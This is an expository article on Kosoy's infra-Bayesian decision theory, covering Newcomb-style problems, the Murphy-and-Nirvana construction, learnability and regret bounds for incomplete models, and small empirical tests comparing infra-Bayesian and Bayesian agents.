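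Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so an agent that follows it takes both boxes and refuses to pay. Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence about the rest of the world. An agent that follows it takes one box, but also refuses to pay, because it already knows how the coin landed. Under updateless decision theory, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility before any observation, so it takes one box and pays. Kosoy agrees with the updateless agent's choices, but she told AXRP that nobody had defined the theory with full mathematical precision before infra-Bayesianism.

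An ordinary environment can't express counterfactual mugging, because its outcomes can't depend on what the agent would have done in a history that didn't happen. Let $q$ be the probability of the prize after heads. At that point Omega hasn't asked the agent for anything, so $q$ is the same for every policy. Paying is worth $5{,}000q-50$ dollars and refusing is worth $5{,}000q$. Refusing is therefore better by \$50 in every ordinary environment, whereas in counterfactual mugging paying is worth \$4,950 and refusing is worth nothing.

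Newcomb's problem is less clear-cut. If the closed box is full with a fixed probability, taking both boxes is better by \$1,000 whatever that probability is. Another way to model the problem is an environment in which taking one box yields \$1 million and taking both yields \$1,000. These payoffs are right, but the box in this model fills in response to the choice, and the model stops working if the agent can look into the box first.

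### Murphy guesses in the predictor's place

Kosoy's construction replaces Omega's prediction with Murphy's guess, which the agent can't see. Omega acts on the guess as it would have acted on its prediction. If the agent later reaches the situation that the guess was about, its action shows whether the guess was right. A right guess leaves the usual payoffs in place, but a wrong one gives the agent a very large reward, which Kosoy and Appel call Nirvana. Since Murphy wants the agent to do badly, Murphy guesses what the agent will actually do.

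In terms of sets, each deterministic policy $\rho$ has its own environment $\mu_\rho$, in which Omega behaves as if it had predicted $\rho$ and any action that contradicts $\rho$ leads to Nirvana. None of these environments responds to the agent's policy, so together they form an incomplete model of the usual kind. Suppose Nirvana is worth infinitely much and every wrong guess has some chance of being exposed. Then $V(\pi,\mu_\rho)$ is infinite whenever $\rho$ differs from the agent's policy $\pi$, and

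$$\min_\rho V(\pi,\mu_\rho)=V(\pi,\mu_\pi).$$

The right-hand side is what $\pi$ earns from a predictor who is always right. A maximin agent therefore picks the policy that does best against such a predictor, which is the updateless choice.

Kosoy worked this out for a counterfactual mugging that repeats forever, with a prize of 1, a payment of 0.1 and a bonus of 2 for a wrong guess. In each round Murphy guesses "pay" or "refuse", and then a coin flip determines whether Omega asks for payment. The table gives the agent's expected reward per round.

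| Agent's policy | Murphy guesses "pay" | Murphy guesses "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0.5\cdot1+0.5\cdot(-0.1)=0.45$ | $0.5\cdot0+0.5\cdot1.9=0.95$ | 0.45 |
| Refuse when asked | $0.5\cdot1+0.5\cdot2=1.5$ | $0$ | 0 |

Paying is the maximin policy, and its guarantee of 0.45 is exactly what an agent that pays earns from a real Omega.

The agent needs the update rule with offsets to carry out this plan. Once Omega has asked for payment, paying yields −0.1 or 1.9 and refusing yields 2 or 0, depending on the guess. An agent that only conditions its environments on the request compares the worst cases, −0.1 for paying and 0 for refusing, and refuses. With offsets, the value of the environment where Murphy guessed "pay" still includes the 0.5 that the agent expected from the prize, so the totals match the table and the agent pays.

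The bonus must be large enough to make wrong guesses unattractive to Murphy. Suppose Omega asks for payment with probability $t$ and otherwise considers the agent for the prize. If the agent pays, its expected reward is $1-t-0.1t$ after a right guess and $t(B-0.1)$ after a wrong one, where $B$ is the bonus. Murphy prefers to guess right only if $B$ is at least $(1-t)/t$. This minimum is 1 for a fair coin but 99 if Omega asks once in a hundred rounds. *Belief functions and decision theory* compares an infinite Nirvana with one that pays the maximum reward of 1 in every later round. The finite version is mathematically more elegant, but it can fail if a test of the guess is very unlikely or far in the future.

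Kosoy told AXRP that the infinite reward began as an ad hoc device. She and Appel then found they could replace it with a transition to an empty set of possibilities, which represents a contradiction. Since the minimum over an empty set is infinite, the agent values the contradiction as it would an infinite reward. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* develops this version using losses between 0 and 1, with Murphy maximizing the expected loss. When an action contradicts the guess, that branch's probability drops out of the total, so the branch adds no loss. In counterfactual mugging with the original stakes, winning \$10,000 has loss 0, getting nothing has loss 0.99 and paying \$100 has loss 1. An agent that pays has an expected loss of 0.5 if Murphy guesses right and 0.495 if Murphy guesses wrong, so Murphy slightly prefers the right guess. An agent that refuses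 has a worst-case loss of 0.99.

The same method handles a case where evidential decision theory goes wrong. A house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cause \$1 million of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner, writes that either there are no termites and the owner will pay \$1,000, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. The blackmailer sends this letter only if it is true. An owner who would pay receives it 99 per cent of the time and has an expected cost of \$10,990, while an owner who would refuse has an expected cost of \$10,000. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites, but the maximin policy is to refuse.

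### Why the policies have to be deterministic

Suppose the agent can randomize in a way that Murphy can't foresee, and pays with probability $q$ when asked. In Kosoy's repeated game its expected reward per round is

- $0.5+0.5\big[-0.1q+2(1-q)\big]=1.5-1.05q$ if Murphy guesses "pay";
- $0.95q$ if Murphy guesses "refuse".

The lower of these is highest when they are equal, at $q=3/4$, where both are 0.7125. The agent therefore prefers paying three quarters of the time to always paying, which guarantees only 0.45. But the difference comes entirely from bonuses for Omega's wrong guesses. If Omega can foresee even the results of the agent's randomization, it never guesses wrong, and the agent actually earns $0.75\cdot0.45$, or about 0.34 per round.

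A larger bonus makes this worse. With a bonus of 100, the agent pays with probability 0.505 and believes it has guaranteed itself about 25 per round, though the largest real reward in the game is 1. With an infinite bonus, every policy that randomizes has an infinite worst-case value, because any guess Murphy makes has some chance of being wrong. Kosoy therefore uses the deterministic version of her formalism for these problems. Her agent may still consult a random number generator, but the generator is part of the environment, and each hypothesis must specify whether Omega can read its output.

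The theorem that a maximin policy is Bayes-optimal for an equilibrium prior relies on private randomization, which these problems have to exclude. If the agent could randomize in private, Murphy's equilibrium strategy would be to guess "pay" with probability 0.475, which would limit the agent to 0.7125. The deterministic agent can guarantee only 0.45. The model represents Omega's prediction by letting Murphy guess after seeing the policy, and the gap between the two values is what Murphy gains from seeing it.

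Kosoy's solution to the predictor problems and the equilibrium-prior theorem thus rest on different versions of the formalism, and one can't apply both to the same agent. Paying is Bayes-optimal for priors over Murphy's guess in which "refuse" has a probability of at least 0.525, but a Bayesian with such a prior pays in the hope of a bonus. A Bayesian who is sure that the guess is "pay" refuses and expects 1.5. No fixed prior over guesses can represent the belief that the guess will match whatever the agent does.

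### Noisy predictors and predictors of probabilities

To model a predictor who sometimes errs, Kosoy adds noise to what Omega does with the guess, but not to the test of whether the guess was right. Suppose Omega acts on the opposite of the guess 10 per cent of the time. An agent that pays then wins the prize after 90 per cent of the favourable tosses and earns 0.40 per round, while one that refuses wins it after 10 per cent and earns 0.05. Wrong guesses still give the agent more than right ones, so Murphy avoids them and the agent pays, as it would at any error rate below 45 per cent. The agent knows the ordinary payoffs that follow Omega's errors, because it will see them. It expects Nirvana only if the noise-free guess is wrong.

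Another extension covers an agent with random bits that Omega can't see. Omega then predicts the probabilities of the agent's actions, and a single action can't prove a probability wrong. Kosoy's solution is to measure Omega's accuracy by the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against its forecasts. In a repeated Newcomb problem, let $p$ be the probability that Omega assigns to one-boxing in a given round. The gambler wins $1/p-1$ dollars if the agent takes one box and loses 1 dollar if it takes both. If $p$ is correct, the bet is fair:

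$$p\Big(\frac1p-1\Big)-(1-p)=0.$$

The agent then considers a family of incomplete models. Model $n$ contains the environments in which the gambler's total winnings always stay below $n$ dollars, and the agent expects Nirvana if they reach $n$ dollars. Kosoy argues that if Omega is accurate, at least one of the models is true and the agent will learn it.

Suppose the agent always takes one box, and Omega fills the box with probability $p$. The gambler never loses, and since $1/p-1$ is at least $1-p$, the sum of $1-p$ over all rounds must stay below $n$, so the expected number of empty boxes is less than $n$ however long the game lasts. With $n=10$ and 10,000 rounds, the agent gets more than 99.9 per cent of the possible millions on average. If the agent always takes both boxes, the gambler loses every round, so Murphy can leave every box empty under the model.

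This test also removes the profit from randomizing. If the agent takes one box with probability $q$, the gambler's average winnings stay at or below zero only if Omega's average $p$ is at least $q$. Murphy can hold that average close to $q$, so in the long run the agent can count on about \$1,000,000$q$ from the closed box plus \$1,000$(1-q)$ from the open one, a total that is highest at $q=1$.

The one-dollar bet fails, however, if the agent keeps randomizing. Suppose the agent decides by tossing a fair coin, and Omega correctly announces $p=1/2$ every time. The gambler wins or loses 1 dollar with equal probability on each bet, and the running total eventually passes any bound, so every model in the family is false even though Omega is accurate. A gambler who stakes only part of a limited purse avoids the problem, because at fair odds the probability of ever multiplying the purse by $k$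 is at most $1/k$. Kosoy also described a more general condition that such a bet meets. Almost surely, an accurate predictor must pass the test at all but finitely many thresholds, and a consistently inaccurate one must fail at every threshold.

### Guesses that nothing tests

The construction works only if a wrong guess has some chance of being exposed. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent would leave the \$1,000 behind on seeing the large box full. The best policy is to leave it behind, which earns \$1 million. But Murphy can guess that the agent would take both boxes. The large box is then empty, and because the agent never faces a full one, the wrong guess is never exposed. The agent is guaranteed only \$1,000 whatever it would do with a full box, so the maximin rule doesn't require it to take only the large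 box.

If Omega's decision depends instead on what the agent would do with an empty box, the method works. An agent that would take only the empty box proves a guess that it would take both wrong once it sees the box is empty, so Murphy has to fill the box. The agent can then take both boxes and get \$1,001,000. *Belief functions and decision theory* explains that perfect predictors cause no difficulty when the agent makes a bad situation worse to prevent it, but they do when the agent must make a good situation worse to make it possible. In the second case, a wrong guess keeps the agent out of the situation that would prove the guess wrong.

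*Formalizing Newcombian problems* calls a problem pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy such that every worse policy differs from it in at least one situation that has nonzero probability under the worse policy. If a repeated problem is pseudocausal, policies that are optimal for the agent's model as the discount factor approaches 1 are also optimal for the problem itself. Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and the termite letter are all pseudocausal. On AXRP, Kosoy described the condition as a standard of fairness under which an environment may punish an agent for what it would do in a situation that doesn't arise, but only if that situation has nonzero probability. She wasn't sure whether this standard is good enough.

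Kosoy and Appel found two ways around the restriction. The first assigns infinitesimal probabilities to situations that never happen. *Belief functions and decision theory* proves that the agent's choices then match maximin over any set of environments that respond to policies, provided that changes far in the future have little effect now. Kosoy told AXRP that this extension makes the mathematics much more complicated. The second adds noise, either to Omega or to the agent's own actions, so that the large box is sometimes full regardless of the guess. Kosoy considers both a little hacky, although learning agents often need some random exploration anyway.

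### Does the bonus change the problem?

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box gets nothing if Omega wrongly predicted it would take two. Critics objected that replacing this payoff with an enormous reward formalizes a different problem.

Kosoy replied that we should judge the agent by its behavior, not by how it represents the world internally. In the repeated problem, an agent that learns this model earns the highest reward available, counted in the original payoffs, so an observer has to concede that it behaves rationally. The model is also consistent with everything the agent sees. If Omega is never wrong, the agent never encounters a case where the model predicts a bonus and the agent doesn't receive it.

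Her reply rests on the view that what would happen if a perfect predictor were wrong depends on the observer. On this view, the answer for the agent is Nirvana. For Omega, it is that the agent would get nothing and learn that its beliefs were false. For a third party, the question is undefined because it asks about an event with probability zero. One of the critics accepted a modified version of the construction, in which the original payoffs stay the same and a bystander offers a billion dollars to anyone who proves Omega wrong.

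The reply is a convincing defence of the agent's behaviour. The bonus affects only how the agent compares policies, and describing a wrong guess as a contradiction avoids even appearing to change the payoff. But the construction does not support worst-case reasoning as such. Suppose the agent instead chose by the best case and lost 2 for a wrong guess. Paying would be worth 0.45 with a right guess and −1.05 with a wrong one, and refusing would be worth 0 with a right guess and −0.5 with a wrong one. The best cases are 0.45 and 0, so this agent also pays. In both versions the agent pays because the model rules out wrong guesses. The argument for maximin therefore has to come from the guarantees it gives a learning agent.

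### Meeting the predictor only once

Kosoy's reply relies on rewards over many rounds, but Nesov's problem has only one. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, the agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so it can't commit beforehand, and it will never meet Omega again. Repetition may also make the problem easier. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an agent facing the offer regularly should pay, to improve its chance of winning \$10,000 in the next round, and adds that causal decision theory seems to agree. This holds if Omega bases its predictions on the agent's record. If Omega simulates the agent afresh each time, paying now doesn't cause a later prize. Success in the repeated problem therefore distinguishes Kosoy's agent from a causal one only if Omega ignores the record.

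In a single encounter, an agent that already holds the right incomplete model still pays, because the policy of paying has a worst case of 0.45. *Belief functions and decision theory* calls such an analysis "cheating, in a sense", since it assumes the right hypothesis without showing that the agent could learn it. Suppose the agent gives probability $w$ to the model with an accurate Omega, and the rest to a model in which the prize doesn't depend on its policy. Paying gains 0.45 per round in the first model and loses 0.05 in the second, so the agent pays only if $w$ is above 0.1. In Newcomb's problem with the original stakes, the threshold for taking one box is 0.001. Evidence can change $w$ over many rounds, but in a single round the choice depends on the agent's initial prior, which the theory doesn't specify.

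Judging from outside doesn't settle the single case either. The policy of paying has an expected gain of \$4,950 when judged before the toss, but the act of paying gives away \$100 for nothing when judged after tails. This is the earlier dispute over ruled-out branches, in which Kosoy's theory uses the judgement made in advance.

With a finite bonus, the number of rounds can determine which policy is maximin. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* considers the transparent boxes with a small probability $\varepsilon$ that Omega fills the large box despite predicting that the agent would take both. In one round, taking only the large box when it is full and taking both have the same worst case, because a contradiction counts for no more than the best ordinary outcome, \$1,001,000. Over many rounds, if Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both, the large box will very likely be full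 at least once, and the agent will contradict the prediction by taking only that box. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the probability that this doesn't happen in 1,000 rounds is about 0.00004. Taking only the full box then becomes the better policy, because Murphy can no longer rely on wrong predictions.

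## Learning when the truth fits only a partial description

Many rounds help an agent only if it can learn which description of its environment is correct. A Bayesian agent uses a prior over environments to do this, and Kosoy's agent uses a prior over incomplete models.

### Priors, regret and learnability

Let $\Phi_1,\Phi_2,\dots$ be a finite or countably infinite list of incomplete models. The prior $\zeta$ gives $\Phi_i$ the weight $\zeta_i>0$, and the weights add up to 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and utility is again the discounted sum $(1-\gamma)\sum_n\gamma^n r_n$. Write

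$$V_\gamma(\pi,\Phi_i)=\min_{\mu\in\Phi_i}V_\gamma(\pi,\mu)$$

for the worst case of policy $\pi$ in model $i$. The agent follows a policy that maximizes $\sum_i\zeta_i V_\gamma(\pi,\Phi_i)$.

Kosoy calls this policy "Bayes-optimal" for $\zeta$. She uses the term in a different sense from the one in earlier sections, because the policy need not maximize expected utility under any single prior over environments. It is a maximin policy for a combined belief. If the hypotheses are fuzzy beliefs $\varphi_i$, the combined belief is

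$$\varphi(\mu)=\sup\Big\{\sum_i\zeta_i\varphi_i(\mu_i)\;:\;\sum_i\zeta_i\mu_i=\mu\Big\}.$$

Putting this into the value formula lets Murphy pick each $\mu_i$ separately, so that

$$V(\pi,\varphi)=1+\inf_{\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots}\sum_i\zeta_i\big(V(\pi,\mu_i)-\varphi_i(\mu_i)\big)=\sum_i\zeta_iV(\pi,\varphi_i).$$

For incomplete models, the combined belief is simply the weighted mixture of the sets.

In this theory, regret is the shortfall from a model's maximin value, not from the best value attainable in the true environment:

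$$R_i(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_\gamma(\pi',\Phi_i)-V_\gamma(\pi,\Phi_i).$$

Regret is never negative. A list of models is learnable if there is a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount factor $\gamma$, whose regret $R_i(\pi_\gamma)$ tends to 0 for every $i$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For each $\gamma$, the same policy has to work for all the models, since the agent doesn't know which is true.

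Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers each round. In model A the left lever always pays 0.8, and the right lever may do anything. In model B the right lever always pays 0.6, and the left one may do anything. The agent can pull left until the lever pays something other than 0.8, and pull right after that. Its regret is 0 in model A and at most $0.6(1-\gamma)$ in model B, where the worst case is that the first pull pays nothing. At $\gamma=0.99$ this bound is 0.006. The two models are therefore learnable. If both are true, the agent earns the higher of their maximin values, 0.8.

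A patient agent will try the left lever even if it gives model A very little weight. At $\gamma=0.99$, trying it beats always pulling right when A's weight exceeds about 0.7 per cent, compared with 27 per cent at $\gamma=0.5$.

If some family of policies $\pi_\gamma$ learns the models, then so do the policies $\pi^*_\gamma$ that are optimal for $\zeta$. The first term of the regret doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so $\pi^*_\gamma$ has the smallest weighted sum of regrets. Hence

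$$\zeta_iR_i(\pi^*_\gamma)\;\le\;\sum_j\zeta_jR_j(\pi^*_\gamma)\;\le\;\sum_j\zeta_jR_j(\pi_\gamma).$$

Every regret on the right-hand side tends to 0 and none exceeds 1, so the sum tends to 0. Dividing by $\zeta_i$ shows that $R_i(\pi^*_\gamma)$ also tends to 0, however small the weight $\zeta_i$ is, although a small weight can slow learning.

The guarantee follows at once. If the true environment $\mu$ belongs to $\Phi_i$, then

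$$V_\gamma(\pi^*_\gamma,\mu)\;\ge\;V_\gamma(\pi^*_\gamma,\Phi_i)\;=\;\max_{\pi'}V_\gamma(\pi',\Phi_i)-R_i(\pi^*_\gamma),$$

so the agent's long-run utility reaches at least the maximin value of every model on the list that is true.

This weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, because at least one of the models still has to be true. An agent can always add the model that contains every environment, which can't be false, but the maximin value of that model is usually worthless.

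### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Suppose an agent's first action permanently commits it to one of two doors. In model A the left door gives a reward of 1 in every round and the right door gives 0, while in model B the rewards are swapped. Each model has a maximin value of 1. An agent that goes left with probability $q$ has regret $1-q$ in model A and $q$ in model B, so its regret is at least 1/2 in one of them. This holds for every discount factor, because the agent learns nothing before it has to choose.

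A policy optimal for $\zeta$ still exists, and it takes the door the prior favours. If that is the wrong door, the agent gets nothing forever. Each of these models contains only one environment, so an ordinary Bayesian faces the same problem.

One remedy is to merge the two models into one. A single model is always learnable because the agent can follow that model's maximin policy, but merging lowers the guarantee from 1 to 1/2, or to 0 if the agent can't randomize in private. Another remedy is to assume that no mistake is permanent. The regret bounds for Kosoy's bandits and in her work with Appel apply to settings where this holds because the agent has the same options, with the same guarantees, in every round.

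### Forecasts that converge to a model

A forecaster takes no actions, so it can't make an irreversible mistake. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, a single forecaster can learn all of them. After each history, it outputs a probability distribution over everything that may follow. If the true distribution belongs to a model on the list, then the distance between the forecast and that model conditioned on the history tends to 0 with probability 1.

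The distance is a version of the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric. It is the largest difference between two distributions' expected values for the same function of the future, among functions whose size and steepness add up to at most 1. Steepness is measured relative to the distance between futures. In Kosoy's example, futures that agree for the next $k$ observations and then differ are $2^{-k}$ apart, so the near future counts most. The result is therefore weaker than the corresponding theorem for Bayesians, in which forecasts of arbitrarily remote events also become reliable.

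In the earlier example, the law is that every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. By Kosoy's theorem, the forecaster's probability that a pair of bits will match tends to 1, both for the next pair and for the pair any fixed number of steps ahead. This holds even if someone chooses the odd-numbered bits after seeing the forecasts, as Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane did to make the Solomonoff predictor fail.

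The proof treats the forecast as the prices in a betting market.

1. Gamblers bet against the forecaster at its own odds. A bet pays some function of the outcome, minus that function's expected value under the forecast. The gambler may let the bet depend continuously on the forecast.
2. For every bet of this kind, some forecast makes it impossible to win. Suppose a gambler believes that the next bit is 1 with probability 0.9. When the forecast is $q$, the gambler makes a bet that pays $(0.9-q)(x-q)$ if the bit turns out to be $x$. A gambler who is right expects to gain $(0.9-q)^2$. If the forecaster announces $q=0.9$, the stake is zero and there is nothing to win. A fixed-point theorem provides such a forecast in general.
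3. The forecaster faces all the gamblers at once. Kosoy limits their budgets and weights them so that together they can never lose more than $\pi^4/36$, about 2.7. The forecaster then treats their bets as one combined bet and makes that impossible to win. Since the whole group never gains and the others can lose only a limited amount, no single gambler's winnings can grow without bound.
4. Each incomplete model has gamblers who profit if it is true. When the forecast lies outside a closed convex set, there is a bet with a positive expected gain under every member of the set. If the forecast kept straying from a true model, the winnings of that model's gamblers would almost surely grow forever, which step 3 rules out.

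The last step works only if the set is convex. If the forecast fell in a gap between members of a non-convex set, there might be no bet that gains under all of them.

MIRI describes the method as a development of logical induction, an earlier scheme for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It adds that an agent can use incomplete models to make predictions about environments at least as complex as itself.

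The theorem doesn't specify how fast the forecasts converge, and Kosoy doesn't address how much computation they require. The theorem also doesn't determine how an agent should act. The forecast is a single distribution, so an agent that maximized expected utility under it would bet even on the odd-numbered bits, which the model doesn't constrain.

### How fast an agent can learn to act

Kosoy and Appel proved learning rates for agents that act. They fix the number of rounds $N$ instead of letting $\gamma$ approach 1. Regret is then $N$ times the model's maximin value per round, minus the agent's expected total reward in the worst environment the model allows. If regret grows more slowly than $N$, the average regret per round approaches zero as $N$ grows.

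Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies an agent that chooses among slot machines, or "arms". Each arm has a fixed credal set unknown to the agent. Whenever the agent pulls an arm, an opponent who has seen everything so far may draw the outcome from any distribution in that arm's set.

One of her examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. The expected number of trips on one road is constant. So is the expected total of trips to the beach and to the cinema, but residents may switch between the two for any reason, including the lights themselves. The unknown constants determine which incomplete model is true, but even the true model doesn't specify the split between beach and cinema. An ordinary bandit algorithm would need that split to follow a fixed distribution. Algorithms for adversarial bandits need the reward to depend on the timing in some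 regular way, a condition that fails if drivers suddenly change their habits once a red light lasts too long.

Kosoy makes four assumptions:

- Each credal set restricts only the expected value of the outcome, which is a list of numbers.
- The restrictions are linear equations.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes at a limited rate.
- The unknown model corresponds to a point in a space with finitely many dimensions, and its coordinates enter the equations linearly.

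If $D_Z$ is the dimension of that space and $D_W$ the number of independent equations, her algorithm has a regret of at most

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N\Big)$$

plus a term that hardly depends on $N$. The symbol $\tilde O$ means that the bound leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. $R$ and $S$ describe the geometry of the problem. $S$, for example, is small if the solutions of the equations meet the edge of the set of possible outcomes at a shallow angle. Because of the square root, a hundred times as many rounds means only about ten times as much regret, so the average per round falls to a tenth.

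The algorithm keeps a list of the models that still fit the data. It picks the one with the highest maximin value and pulls that model's best arm until it has enough data to shorten the list. It is optimistic about which model is true but assumes the worst that model allows. If the favoured model is wrong, the outcomes may soon rule it out. If what the favoured model allows for a badly chosen arm is always at least some fixed distance from what the true model allows, the regret grows only logarithmically with $N$.

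Kosoy also proves lower bounds, which hold for every algorithm and show that any bound of this form must depend on $R$, $S$ and $D_Z$. It is unknown whether it must also depend on $D_W$. The second assumption matters a great deal. For one family of models that consist of inequalities instead of equations, regret grows at least as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, where $D$ is the dimension. For $D=21$ the exponent is 0.9, so the average regret after a million rounds is still about a quarter of its initial scale. This is a significant restriction because much partial knowledge takes the form of inequalities, such as a lower limit on how often a machine pays.

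Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, drop the linear structure and let a model assign any closed convex set of outcome distributions to each action. They assume that the agent knows how actions and outcomes determine its reward, and that one of the models in its class is true. They measure regret against the maximin value partly because regret against a more familiar benchmark, the best fixed action in hindsight, must grow exponentially with the number of steps per episode in some problems.

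Whether an agent can learn a class of models depends on how much it can lose by mistaking one model for another. Appel and Kosoy measure this with the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Suppose an opponent picks a model whose predictions are within roughly $\varepsilon$ of the agent's current estimate, so that the agent can hardly tell the two apart. The coefficient is the largest expected shortfall the opponent can cause when the agent chooses its actions to keep that shortfall as small as possible.

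If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and the agent can estimate the model well enough, its regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^p$ for some $p < 1$. No algorithm can guarantee such a bound if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$. The exact rate is less certain. For example, when the coefficient is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the upper bound on regret is about $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound is about $T^{1/2}$.

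A betting market is again used to estimate the model, this time with wealth that changes hands. Each model has one bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true model gains whenever the odds stray from that model, so the odds can't stray for long. The error in each round is the squared Hellinger distance, which lies between 0 and 1. For 1,000 models, the total error over all rounds is at most 12.2 with 99 per cent probability, however many rounds there are. This bound is close to the one for ordinary Bayesian updating.

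An agent with incomplete models must also guard against an error that a Bayesian avoids by predicting well. Suppose a true model guarantees that an arm yields a reward of at least 0.7, the arm yields 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction never contradicts the model, but the agent overrates the arm and may neglect a better one. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that always bets that rewards will be lower than predicted and gains wealth if the predictions are too high.

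For Kosoy's linear bandits, their method improves the dependence on $D_Z$ from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$. They also treat episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where an opponent picks each transition from an unknown set. Every episode starts afresh, so a mistake can cost no more than one episode. Over $T$ episodes, the regret is at most

$$\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{S^3AT}\big),$$

whereas the best earlier bound was $\tilde O(H^2(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3})$. The earlier result allowed larger rewards, which accounts for its extra factor of $H$. Apart from that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is the smaller one only when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$. With ten states and four actions, that takes 40 million episodes.

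Their algorithm for these episodes is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any efficient algorithm can achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt T$. This matters because Kosoy intended incomplete models for agents with limited computing power, and so far the bounds only limit the data such an agent needs.

### Tests on small problems

Aryal and colleagues implemented infra-Bayesian updating and maximin choice, and they report four kinds of test in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. All the tests measure regret as the shortfall from the best policy for the true environment, not from a model's maximin value.

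The first test compares the program with a Bayesian agent when the program's set has only one element. Both agents choose between two arms that pay 1 or 0 with fixed probabilities, and both start from a uniform prior over the same grid of possible probabilities. When they use the same random numbers, their choices and regret are identical in all four environments tested. The theory requires this match, so the test checks the program but can't show that either way of reasoning is better.

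In the second test, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities in every round, so past results don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4.

Aryal and colleagues compare the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesians who are certain of one corner of the allowed region. A Bayesian who is sure that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 always pulls the first arm. If they are 0.3 and 0.8, this agent loses 0.5 per round, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent never loses more than 0.3. But as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region values the arms at 0.5 and 0.6, and pulls the second arm, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. The test shows only that a Bayesian's choice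 depends on a prior that the intervals don't determine.

The infra-Bayesian agent's regret isn't the lowest possible either. An agent that could randomize in private and pulled the second arm with probability 5/8 would have an expected regret of at most 0.19 per round. Maximin happens to have lower worst-case regret here than the unluckiest Bayesian, but it isn't designed to minimize regret.

The third test is the only one in which the infra-Bayesian agent learns while facing Knightian uncertainty. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents don't know which is which. These are the only rewards in a "safe" world, but in a "risky" world the 0.7 arm also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent starts with ordinary probabilities for which arm is the 0.7 arm but none for whether the world is risky. The two Bayesian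 agents start with probabilities for both. The "greedy" one always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward. The other uses Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and doing what is best under that hypothesis.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
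| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a trap that is triggered on 1 per cent of pulls. The trapped arm is then worth $0.7-10=-9.3$ per pull, which is 9.6 less than the other arm. A median regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm, and 609.6 to about 64. In a safe world, each pull of the poorer arm adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's 39.6 means that it typically pulls the poorer arm in 99 of the 100 rounds.

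The test shows that refusing to put a probability on the danger protects an agent from badly underestimating it, but loses a lot of reward when the danger is rare. An agent can also be cautious without Knightian uncertainty. On the same figures, a greedy Bayesian that knows which arm yields more reward avoids that arm whenever $0.7-10\alpha$ is less than 0.3, where $\alpha$ is the probability it assigns to a risky world, so any probability above 4 per cent is enough. A Bayesian that began at even odds would have been about as careful as the infra-Bayesian agent, but Aryal and colleagues tested only priors of 1 and 99 per cent.

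The test also leaves out the long-run guarantee. The infra-Bayesian agent treats "safe" and "risky" as one merged model, so it is guaranteed only that model's maximin value, about 0.3 per round. It avoids the higher-reward arm and so never gathers evidence that the arm is harmless. If the agent instead had a prior over two separate models, it could try that arm until the first catastrophe. In a risky world, this would take 100 pulls on average, with a total loss of about 960. That loss is ruinous over 100 rounds but averages less than 0.001 per round over a million.

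The last test is Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds \$1, and the opaque box holds \$10 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the dollar behind. The predictor's accuracy $\alpha$ ranges from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1. Taking only the opaque box is worth $10\alpha$ dollars on average, and taking both is worth $10(1-\alpha)+1$, so the two are equal at $\alpha=0.55$. At $\alpha=0.8$, they are worth \$8 and \$3. On average over 1,000 episodes, the program took only the opaque box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below.

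Aryal and colleagues told the program the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depends on the agent's policy. The program had nothing to learn and faced no Knightian uncertainty, and it didn't need Kosoy's device of letting Murphy guess in the predictor's place. Any agent that compares whole policies or follows evidential decision theory would have made the same choices. The test shows that the program can handle rewards that depend on the agent's policy, but it is not evidence for maximin.

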